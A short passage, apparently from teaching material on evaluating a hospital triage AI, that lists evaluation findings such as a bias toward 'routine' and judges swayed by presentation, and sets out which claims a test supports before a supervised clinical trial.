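| Most serious disagreements leave patients waiting too long | The system leans towards "routine", the commonest answer | Report errors separately for each level of urgency |
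| Judges prefer the system's advice but overlook planted errors | Presentation is influencing the judges | Repeat the comparison with only the decision and a short reason |

Suppose the system agrees with the three clinicians about as often as they agree with each other, misses none of the 300 emergencies, and, according to the reviewers, makes dangerous choices no more often than a colleague does. The hospital could then claim that, for patients like those in the test, other senior clinicians judge the system's decisions comparable to a senior clinician's, and that it probably misses no more than about 1% of the emergencies they recognise.

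That would justify a supervised trial in which clinicians see the system's advice but make the decisions. The advice can change who waits and for how long, so clinicians should keep labelling the new situations it creates, as experts do in DAgger. The hospital couldn't yet claim that patients do better with the system, or that the system is better than the clinicians it learned from. To find out, the hospital would have to compare outcomes for similar patients treated with and without the advice.
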